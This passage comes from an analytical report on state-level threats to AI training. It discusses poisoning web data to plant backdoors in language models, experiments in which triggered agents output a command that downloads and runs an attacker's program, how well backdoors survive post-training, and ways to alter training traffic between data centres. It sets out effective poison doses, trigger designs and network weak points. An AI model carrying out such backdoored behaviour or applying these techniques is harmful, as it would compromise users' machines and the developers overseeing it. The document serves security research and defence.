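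Code fared far better, with the filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, passing 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Two thirds of a hand-checked sample of the Poison Fountain code contained invented functions, misused functions or broken logic, but the filters checked only whether code was well formed, not whether it was correct. For a state that wants a model to write exploitable software, this is the most encouraging result of the group. But it covers only filtering, and the code would first have to be in repositories that the developer chose to collect.

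### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne have only one source for their claim that someone backdoored DeepSeek R1, a blog post titled *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). The post describes how R1 dropped its restrictions in response to a short prompt that mentioned Pliny, who publishes jailbreaks for many models in a public code repository under that pseudonym. It states that the prompt worked without web access and concludes that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository.

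That conclusion rests on the model's behaviour alone. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator did not examine any training data or report a control test, such as the same prompt with an invented name, or the same prompt on a model trained before the repository existed. R1 may have learned about Pliny from ordinary discussion on the web, or it may have complied with almost any request of that sort. In one place, the post makes a weaker claim, that the models were trained on the repository or "partially informed by" it.

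Pliny also got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from Alibaba, to produce obscene lyrics around the same time, but the cause was different. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched instructions he had put online months earlier. The model read that text while answering, so it did not have to be in the training data. Some observers still called the incident poisoning.

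DeepSeek quite possibly trained on Pliny's repository, since developers collect public code in bulk. But the published evidence does not establish that it did, so the case should not count as a confirmed poisoning of a commercial model.

### The Pravda network

The nearest thing to a state campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. They republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic commentators in dozens of languages, and by one estimate publish 3.6 million articles a year. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites have very few readers, with about 955 visitors a month to one of the English ones, which led researchers to suspect that the network was aimed at search engines and AI models.

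NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. In NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 responses and rebutted them in 48%. They linked to Pravda articles in 56 responses.

Press coverage, such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), recast NewsGuard's report as a finding about training. The report's opening sentence refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", although later passages also discuss training data. The details point to live search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the report came out, and no developer could have trained a model on it and released that model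 in that time.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with four chatbots and found much lower rates. Of 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was disputed. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for relying on obscure questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as doubtful. The prompts probably explain part of the gap, since a third of NewsGuard's were written to elicit misinformation and another third assumed that the claim was true.

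Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that only the Pravda sites had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to data voids, topics on which a search engine finds nothing better. They take this as evidence against deliberate manipulation, which seems too strong, because a network that deliberately targeted neglected topics would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose. Their results do make it unlikely that the network has broadly shifted chatbots' answers. But all four chatbots could search the web, so the results provide little evidence about whether the network affected their training.

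The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) provides better evidence on that side. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a full directory of its pages for crawlers to follow. Links from other sites may also help crawlers find the pages. The lab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in many language editions of Wikipedia.

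If only 1% of those 40,000 articles survived filtering, 400 would reach the corpus. A publishing network like this can therefore supply as much text as the poisoning experiments used. However, the articles push opinions openly and contain no known trigger, and a developer can remove thousands of them at once by blocking a domain. NewsGuard objects that the network keeps adding domains and that its stories also appear elsewhere. A state planting a backdoor would presumably avoid a network that researchers already watch.

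DFRLab also tested whether archived propaganda had reached a model. The researchers prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has no post-training, with the first sentence of an article and checked whether it continued the article word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so they tested older material. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It did not reproduce anything from a site in another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The model could not have learned articles by Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, from the archive, because scripts loaded the text and the archive had saved empty pages.

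Verbatim recall is good evidence that a text was in the training data, but its absence proves little, since models train on much text that they cannot reproduce. Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger pages, or the model may have trained on each page only once and not memorised it.

### What the attacker cannot choose

The same Poison Fountain text was about 500 times more likely to survive the public C4 pipeline than the public DCLM-baseline pipeline. To get 250 such documents into a corpus, an attacker would need about 500 in the crawl with C4 and about 250,000 with DCLM-baseline. Anyone can download these pipelines and test text against them, but frontier developers keep their filters private. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also note that AI companies don't disclose what their crawlers fetch or store.

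The 0.13% figure is for comments in one open corpus, and the figure for a frontier model could be much higher or lower. Stricter filters, rewriting and a larger share of licensed or purchased text would reduce it. A crawler that visits more pages than Common Crawl, or revisits them more often, might raise it.

The set of pages open to crawlers is changing too. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. If careful publishers block crawlers while propaganda sites invite them, hostile text will make up a larger share of the text available for training, unless developers license the blocked material.

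The attacker also has little control over timing. If a moderator deletes a poisoned comment before the crawler visits, the crawler won't collect it, but a comment that stays up for years gives researchers more time to find it.

A poisoner also cannot target a single company, because any developer who trains on the poisoned pages may pick up the backdoor, including developers in the attacker's own country. Each affected model gives someone else a chance to discover the backdoor.

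## From poisoned web text to an agent that runs a command

For the attack to work, a poisoned document in the training corpus must change how the finished product behaves. The experiments with 250 documents did not test this. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out its output, so a backdoored agent could give an attacker control of the user's machine. But post-training on clean data might erase what the model learned from a few poisoned web pages.

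Hu and colleagues followed the poison through every stage of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an assistant for the command line, the text interface engineers use to control computers. Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 example answers taught the models to follow requests and write commands. Preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers favoured the safer answer in each pair, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct commands on 200 practice tasks.

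The planted behaviour was a fixed command that makes the computer download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace the program on the server at any time, so one memorised command can serve many purposes.

### Two kinds of document and two kinds of trigger

Some poisoned documents were demonstrations, which were invented conversations where the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were declarations, which looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that the trigger calls for the command.

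Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the 4-billion-parameter models, after all post-training, models trained on declarations produced the command on 92.7% of prompts with one type of trigger, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the other type, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a learned way of replying but does not correct a false "fact", which the model can use in any format. They did not test this explanation directly.

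Consistent with this, *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated many fabricated documents as obviously machine-written, yet still took on their claims when trained on them. So developers can't rely on a model to discount dubious documents during training, although they could ask one to screen documents beforehand.

The first type of trigger was an ordinary string, a kind of file path that might appear on one company's computers. The user's own request can contain it, so the attacker does not have to do anything after planting the documents. This type of trigger would suit a state that wants to reach a single organisation. The backdoor also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the success rate was 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on paths that were in the documents, so the model had learned the general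 pattern.

The second type was a rare string, a sequence of characters that normal text does not contain. The attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a support ticket.

### How often the finished agents gave the command

Hu and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 prompts per trigger and collected 32 answers to each prompt. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contains the command. An appendix gives the success rate for single answers. The table shows both measures for the declaration design after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

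| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The averages rise with model size in every column. The increase is large for the ordinary string, and the weakest 4-billion-parameter run scored higher than the strongest run at either smaller size. The trend is less certain for the rare string because the ranges overlap.

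Counting any success in 32 tries makes sense for a spy who needs only one foothold and whose failures go unnoticed because the agent does its normal work. The single-try success rates, about one in two for the ordinary string and one in 55 for the rare one, are more relevant to an attacker who needs a particular action at a particular moment.

The two measures also show how unevenly the backdoor worked. If every try on every prompt had the same independent chance p of success, the share of prompts with at least one success would be:

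1 − (1 − p)^32

In the strongest rare-string run, p was 3.96%, for which the formula would give 73%, but the actual figure was 20%. About four fifths of the prompts never produced the command, and the rest produced it in roughly one try in five. Repeating a request that has failed many times would therefore help an attacker less than the formula implies.

Part of the gap between the two triggers may come from the test prompts. Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on routine tasks, such as searching files or reading logs, and excluded requests to download or install anything. They tested the ordinary string in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a natural response. The command therefore suited those requests better, though the ordinary string may also be a better trigger.

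The poisoned models behaved normally on clean inputs. After post-training, they did not give the attacker's command in response to any of 300 standard command-line requests. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they gave the command in at most 0.06% of answers. Models trained without poison never produced it, even when the trigger was present. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

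Hu and colleagues describe no test with setup requests that name a different company, so these checks do not show how narrowly the ordinary-string backdoor was targeted. If it also fired on those requests, it would reach more machines than the attacker intended, and the developer would be more likely to come across it.

The agents were also quite limited. Each wrote a single reply, and even the clean 4-billion-parameter model exactly matched the reference command only 11.9% of the time. The team searched the replies for the attacker's command but did not run it, though a second model judged that 98.5% of a sample of the ordinary-string commands would have worked. The experiment shows that poisoned web text can make a model write a harmful command after post-training, but not that a capable agent would do so midway through a long task while other software checks its commands.

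### How many documents a dependable command needs

The full dose of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, averaging about 200 tokens each. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string had a 1.4% success rate, measured in a single run, which came to 0.07% per try, or about one answer in 1,400. The same tasks without the trigger produced no commands, which suggests that the poison had some effect, but the backdoor was too unreliable to plan an operation around.

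Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for gibberish, but theirs were about eight times as long as those used for the command backdoor. The two doses therefore contained similar amounts of text, 420,000 tokens for gibberish and about 500,000 for the command. A dose of roughly this size made models of up to 13 billion parameters reliably produce gibberish, but hardly ever made a 4-billion-parameter agent produce a specific command. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent had also gone through post-training, but the harder behaviour clearly needed more poison, whether measured in documents or tokens.

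Hu and colleagues also tried the ordinary-string trigger at low doses, in single runs, with less training text for the smaller models. With 250 documents, the trigger never worked at any of the three model sizes. These documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, less than the dose that had failed to produce gibberish, so the failure is not surprising. With 2,500 documents, the trigger had no effect after post-training at 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 billion parameters, where the trigger worked best, Hu and colleagues tested nothing between 250 documents and the full 500,000, so the number needed for a dependable command could lie anywhere in that range.

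In another run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, with 50,000 poisoned documents, responded to the rare string on 20.8% of prompts. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of poisoned documents, responded on 0.8%. The poisoned share of the smaller model's data was two and a half times as high, which could mean that the share matters for this behaviour, contrary to the gibberish results. But the smaller model's response rate was also far above the 4.0% average for models of its size at the full dose, which was ten times as many poisoned documents. Chance probably explains much of the difference between the two models, so this single run is weak evidence that the share matters.

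A few hundred documents were enough to make the tested models produce gibberish, but the only backdoor shown to make an agent reliably give a command took about half a million. If larger corpora required the same number, an attacker relying on web comments would need more than 12 million of them to stay online, because only about 4% survived extraction and filtering in the earlier simulation. If the required share stayed at 0.1% instead, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would have to include 75 million documents of this length.

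A state could publish half a million documents, since the Pravda network reportedly publishes several million articles a year. Hiding them would be harder, because every document has to teach the same command, including the address of the attacker's server, and an investigator who finds one can search the stored corpus for the others. The backdoor also becomes useless if the attacker loses control of that address.

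A backdoor without a fixed command would avoid this weakness. For example, it could make the model write a different subtle flaw into each customer's code. Hu and colleagues do not settle whether poisoned pretraining data can make such a behaviour as durable as a memorised string.

### What post-training erases

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, later training hardly weakened the backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the ordinary string succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rare string succeeded on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% at the same three stages.

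Both rates were lower right after pretraining. The rate for the ordinary string averaged 30.2%, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%, and the rate for the rare string was 0.4%. The models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies with commands. Clean fine-tuning taught them that format, which allowed the backdoor to take effect more often. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears after clean fine-tuning.

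Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training was mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave in response to a trigger and found that safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was more likely to persist in larger models. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the backdoor was added after pretraining with large amounts of malicious data, so the result is weak evidence about text planted on the web.

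When Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data, the outcome depended on the behaviour they tried to plant. After post-training, a trigger for gibberish still worked on up to 100% of prompts, another trigger still made models repeat their private instructions, and a planted preference for certain products also persisted. Only the jailbreak attack failed. Its trigger still disturbed the model's answers, often making them incoherent, but did not make them measurably less safe.

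The most likely reason is that safety training directly counteracts a jailbreak. It shows the model many harmful requests and rewards refusals, which is the opposite of what the poisoned data trained it to do. Nothing in the safety training data deals with a string that makes the model output gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn the more complicated behaviour in the first place, since they had seen only about 5% of the usual training text.

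A backdoor placed directly in a model's parameters can also fade. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied coding agents that send a file of credentials to an outside server when they read a trigger. They trained this behaviour into finished models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might. They tested each model once on each of 100 tasks containing the trigger. Before the further training, all three models sent the credentials 100% of the time. Clean supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 8%, 20% and 7%, in order of model size. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

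When further training erases a backdoor, most of the erasing thus seems to come from supervised fine-tuning and rather little from reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned agents that could already write commands, using tasks close to those in which the backdoor operated. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models that were learning to write commands for the first time, and their poison stated a rule instead of demonstrating it. Either difference could explain why the same kind of training removed most of one backdoor and brought out the other.

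These results also matter for tampering with updates. An attacker who changes the parameters during pretraining does not have to get any text past a filter. But the backdoor still has to survive everything the developer does afterwards, which can reduce its success rate from 100% at the time of the attack to 7% in the released product.

### Why larger models kept less of a planted preference

Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. The training experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* seem to suggest the opposite. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that included claims that one company was better than a rival. The claims had no trigger. They measured the claims' effect by comparing the probability each model gave to a statement favouring the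 promoted company with the probability it gave to the same statement with the names swapped.

With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, pretraining raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift (7.4 of 18.6 points), the 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%. The smallest model also kept more than the largest at lower poison rates, about 60% compared with about 20%. The shifts left in the larger models were mostly between 1 and 3 points, too small to measure precisely with 20 comparisons per pair of companies.

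The two trends don't directly contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues calculated how much of an effect remained after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues reported how often the final model gave the command. They had no meaningful figure from before fine-tuning, because the pretrained models did not yet know the format. A larger model could lose a bigger share of what it learned from the poison and still write the command more often, because it learned the association better and is better at writing commands.

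It probably also matters that clean data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning has little opportunity to correct the model's response to it. A general preference affects ordinary answers, so clean conversations that teach a balanced tone can correct it without mentioning either company.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Graf and colleagues took their pairs of companies from Zhang and colleagues, who also planted preferences without a trigger. Those preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters after both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found something similar for broader tendencies. When they added documents about badly or well behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, the effects on the models' own behaviour weakened during post-training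 but did not disappear.

Repetition may be part of the answer. Graf and colleagues drew all the poison for each model from 40 short examples and gave larger models proportionally more training text. At the highest poisoning rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model must have seen each example roughly 20,000 times, about 20 times as often as the smallest model. It may have memorised the wording more than the opinion, and memorised wording could easily lose its influence once fine-tuning changes the conversation format. Hu and colleagues' documents varied far more in subject and style.

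The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap. The largest model in one had 1.3 billion parameters, and the smallest in the other had 0.6 billion. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how a model hundreds of times larger would behave.

### Midtraining and frontier scale

Hu and colleagues left out midtraining, which for Olmo 3 used as many tokens as their entire pretraining. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor fade slowly during clean training, so that much clean text might weaken one considerably. But poison that passes the quality filters could enter midtraining too, and the developer might then train on it more than once. The worked problems in midtraining data could also help a model express a planted rule, as fine-tuning did. No result yet shows which effect would be strongest.

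Post-training was also brief. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it used about 6% as much processor time as pretraining, and the reinforcement learning consisted of 200 tasks that each needed a single reply. Commercial coding agents are trained on tasks with many steps. Reinforcement learning had little effect in these experiments, but that may not be true of a run hundreds of times longer.

The best evidence from longer pretraining concerns a simpler behaviour. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted harmless triggers in open models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. One trigger switched the model from English to French and another from English to German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned examples, scattered through the data so that the model saw each example once. The triggers worked on about 90% of test documents in the smallest model,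 98% to 99% in the middle one and 99% in the largest.

Even the largest of these models was trained on more than 80 tokens per parameter, at least twice as many as any model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. A model can therefore learn a simple backdoor even when trained on far more clean text than the 2025 experiments used. But Godey and colleagues tested only one dose, about a hundred times the 250 documents, so their result does not show how few documents would have been enough. They also report no success rates for the versions they fine-tuned into assistants.

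Their method could help fill these gaps. Zhang and colleagues had already proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check at the end how well the backdoors work. If a frontier developer also checked after each stage, it could measure what midtraining and full-length post-training do to pretraining poison, at a scale that few outside researchers could afford.

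## What it takes to alter traffic between data centres

An attacker who alters updates must reach the link between two sites, but doesn't have to get text past a filter. Intelligence services have reached such links before. In *NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say*, Gellman and Soltani (2013) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly broken into the main connections between Yahoo's data centres and between Google's. The NSA ran the operation, MUSCULAR, with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The evidence came from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and from interviews with officials.

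### MUSCULAR

The collectors processed and sent back 181,280,466 new records in the 30 days to 9 January 2013, about 6 million a day, according to the documents as reported by Iowa Public Radio. The records included metadata, such as who had emailed whom and when, and content such as text, audio and video. The Washington Post reported that the British operators of the collection site let the NSA supply 100,000 search terms, more than twice as many as it used in PRISM, its better-known programme for obtaining data from internet companies.

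The agencies could read this traffic because the companies had not encrypted it. An NSA sketch of where the public internet meets Google's internal network marks the server where encryption of users' connections ended. Beyond that server, data travelled unencrypted over cables that Google regarded as its own. In a statement quoted in Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013), Google's chief lawyer said the company was "outraged" at interception from "our private fiber networks".

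Google had already begun to encrypt traffic between its data centres when the story broke. Yahoo announced the following month that it would do the same by the end of March 2014, and Microsoft made a similar promise in December 2013.

MUSCULAR is good evidence that a state can reach private fibre between data centres, apparently without the owners noticing. But the agencies only copied the traffic. A tap can copy traffic by diverting a little of the light while the rest continues to its destination. To alter traffic, an attacker needs equipment in the path that stops each packet, changes it and sends it on at full speed. Inserting that equipment into a cable interrupts the signal, which the operator's monitoring should record. An attacker who controls a router already on the path avoids this interruption.

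Other Snowden documents described an NSA system that sent forged replies to people's web browsers. The forgery worked by reaching the browser before the real reply, so the NSA did not have to remove or change anything on the link. No public evidence shows a state rewriting bulk traffic between a company's data centres.

### What crosses the links today

These links now also carry models in training. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a data centre in Atlanta that opened in October 2025 and shares training runs with another in Wisconsin. The two sites, both called Fairwater, are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft plans to connect more sites and says the users include OpenAI and its own superintelligence team.

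According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), training jobs with trillions of parameters are outgrowing single facilities. Microsoft built a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre so that processors in different states can exchange gradients at every step. Some of the fibre is new, and some is repurposed fibre that the company acquired years ago.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all carrying out plans to train large models across several campuses, and that Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra in more than one data centre. Developers rarely disclose which of their current models they trained across multiple sites, or which routes the traffic between those sites took.

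The amount of data depends heavily on how often the sites exchange updates. If a model has a trillion parameters and a site sends a two-byte number for each one, a full update is 2 terabytes. The table is based on a training step of 10 seconds and a run of 700,000 steps, about as many as Olmo 3's, so the run lasts 81 days. The right-hand column uses the 500-step interval from Kryś and colleagues' example, which would suit a method such as DiLoCo.

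| | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in the run | 700,000 | 1,400 |
| Average rate from each site | 1,600 gigabits per second | 3.2 gigabits per second |
| Total sent by each site | 1.4 million terabytes | 2,800 terabytes |
| 20-terabyte discs needed to record it | 70,000 | 140 |

The values for real systems will differ, because sites can send fewer bits per number or spread an update over the whole interval. The ratio of 500 between the columns matters more than the exact values.

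When sites exchange updates only every 500 training steps, an attacker has fewer chances to alter one, but each update covers more training. The attacker can also use much simpler equipment because there is less traffic to rewrite. One well-built server could probably rewrite traffic at 3 gigabits per second, whereas 1,600 gigabits per second would require hardware comparable to the operator's own.

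Any delay caused by tampering is also a problem for the attacker if the run synchronises at every step. Microsoft's engineers explain that one slow part leaves the other processors idle, so they have a strong reason to investigate a link that slows down. A site that trains alone for 83 minutes between exchanges can tolerate a short delay. It can also use ordinary long-distance lines, which are more likely to pass through other companies' equipment.

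An attacker could also reach the dedicated fibre. Light in a long cable needs amplifying about every 80 to 100 kilometres, so a 700-mile route has at least a dozen places, often small unattended buildings, where somebody could get at the fibre. Operators can't guard the whole route as closely as they guard a data centre, so they rely on encryption.

### How authenticated encryption stops an alteration

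Ordinary networks check packets for errors. The sender computes a checksum, a short number derived from the packet's contents, and the receiver computes it again. This catches bits flipped by noise but does not stop an attacker, because the calculation uses no secret, so anyone who changes the packet can attach a matching checksum.

Encryption that only hides data isn't enough either. Many ciphers combine the data p with a secret stream of bits s to produce the ciphertext c:

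c = p ⊕ s

The symbol ⊕ means that each 1 in s flips the corresponding bit of p, while each 0 leaves it alone. The receiver, who also knows s, applies it again to recover p. If an attacker flips some bits of the ciphertext, marked by the 1s in d, the receiver gets:

(c ⊕ d) ⊕ s = p ⊕ d

With some forms of encryption, flipping bits in the encrypted traffic flips the same bits in the decrypted data. One bit of each number in an update holds its sign, so an attacker who knew where that bit was could turn 0.2 into −0.2 without knowing the key or the number. This could spoil a training run, but it would be a poor way to plant a backdoor, because the attacker could not see the update or choose a precise change to it.

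Authenticated encryption closes this gap with a tag, a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute. The two ends first agree on a key k and check each other's identity. For every packet, the sender encrypts the data and computes

t = T(k, n, h, c)

where n is the packet's number in the sequence, h is the header that the receiver needs to process it, and c is the ciphertext. The sender transmits the tag t with the packet. The receiver uses its own copy of the key to compute the tag again from what arrived. If even one bit of the packet has changed, the two tags almost certainly differ and the receiver discards the packet before the training software sees it. The packet number stops an attacker from recording a genuine packet and sending it again later.

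Tags are usually 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Someone guessing a billion tags per second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of getting a forged packet accepted. The 2-terabyte update fills about 220 million packets of 9,000 bytes, and each has its own tag.

Three common protocols apply this idea at different points. MACsec protects traffic between two neighbouring network devices. IPsec can protect it between two gateways or two computers, with any number of routers in between. TLS, which secure websites use, protects a connection between two programs. If a check fails, IPsec drops the packet, as does MACsec in its strict setting, while TLS closes the connection.

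An attacker without the key can still block or delay traffic. If the training system is designed to continue when a site drops out, blocking one site's packets would remove its contribution from some rounds. This would give the attacker a little influence over which text the model learns from, but no way to add their own update.

### Which links have encryption by default

Cloud operators publish general rules about encrypting their networks, but they rarely discuss training traffic. Microsoft says it uses MACsec to encrypt Azure traffic whenever it moves between data centres outside physical boundaries the company controls. An answer on its support forum, *Does Azure GRS replicate data securely?* (2023), adds that this protection is on by default within and between regions. The encryption runs in the network hardware at full line speed, with no measurable increase in delay. Google and Amazon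 make similar general commitments about traffic between their facilities.

If those rules apply to training networks, an attacker who splices into the fibre gets ciphertext they cannot usefully change. No public document confirms that they do, and Microsoft's two Fairwater announcements do not mention encryption. Still, it would be surprising if the company had exempted its most valuable traffic from rules that cover ordinary customers' backups, especially since MACsec's low delay removes one reason to do so.

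Microsoft's ExpressRoute and Amazon's AWS Direct Connect, which provide private links between customers and the cloud, do not encrypt traffic by default. On the version of ExpressRoute that supports MACsec encryption, the customer has to turn it on and supply a key. Direct Connect offers both MACsec and IPsec. A developer that trains partly in its own buildings and partly in a rented cloud might use such a link and assume it is protected because it is private, as Google did before 2013.

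Even when the customer turns on MACsec, it may cover only part of the route. According to Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview*, it encrypts traffic between the customer's router and Google's edge routers, but not within Google. Google recommends adding IPsec or TLS.

Configuration can also undo the protection. Some equipment has a setting that sends traffic unencrypted when the two ends fail to agree on a key, so that a fault doesn't cut the connection. Another MACsec setting counts packets with bad tags but lets them through, which is useful for testing a new link. If either setting is left on, an attacker may be able to alter traffic on a link that the operator's records list as encrypted.

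Encryption is less common inside a cluster, where processors often write directly into each other's memory at very high speed, bypassing the software that would normally run TLS. Microsoft offers encryption between virtual machines as a separate feature. An attacker on the cable between sites cannot reach this internal traffic, but an intruder inside the cluster's network may find updates unencrypted.

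### Stolen keys and compromised equipment

A state that cannot forge the tag without the key can try to obtain the key. An insider might copy it, or an intruder might take it from the system that stores and distributes keys. With the key, the attacker can read an update, change it and attach a correct tag. They still need equipment in the path, and they must keep track of the working keys as the two ends replace them, which many networks do frequently.

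An attacker may gain more from compromising a router than from stealing a key. With MACsec, each network device decrypts the packets it receives and encrypts them again before sending them on, so an update is briefly readable inside every router it passes through. An attacker who controls one of those routers can alter the update there, and the router will compute a valid tag for the altered version. Running IPsec or TLS from one training server to another would prevent this, because the routers in between would never hold the key.

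States have long broken into network equipment. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recalls that the Snowden documents showed the NSA hacking networks, putting backdoors into hardware and standards, and collecting unencrypted traffic in bulk. In August 2025, US and allied agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had broken into routers at telecommunications companies around the world, including large backbone routers, and modified some of them to keep long-term access. That campaign was for spying, but someone who controls a backbone router could also alter traffic.

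An attacker who can predict the random numbers a device uses to make its keys can also work out those keys, and then the tags offer no protection. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that the NSA inserted a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software that could let an attacker decrypt IPsec traffic. Outside researchers traced this to Dual_EC, in which someone had replaced a constant with their own and so could use the same kind of weakness the NSA had designed.

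The attacker could also break into a training server at one of the sites. The server would then send an altered update with a valid tag, because the alteration happened before encryption. This is no longer tampering in transit, and it gives the attacker simpler options, such as changing a stored copy of the model or the training data.

Unlike someone tapping a cable, an intruder who breaks into a router or server has to get past the company's own defences and leaves traces in systems that its staff can inspect. MUSCULAR showed what a state could do with access to an unencrypted cable. The same access yields very little on a properly encrypted link, so a state would also need a second operation against keys or equipment.

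### The December 2026 cryptography disclosure

The remaining possibility is that the cryptography itself fails. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies backed a faster move, including the large cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

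Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the news a day later. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as calling the discovery new and valid. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security". This should reassure bank customers more than a company whose likely attacker is a foreign intelligence service.

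Anthropic (2026) then published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies promptly told the US government and are withholding their methods. They will now switch their own systems earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027, and critical systems will finish before the rest.

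None of these statements names an algorithm. According to Soghoian, neither does NIST's 3 December statement (NIST, 2026), though the agency promised an earlier date for retiring older methods. So nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can say whether the findings affect the links between training sites.

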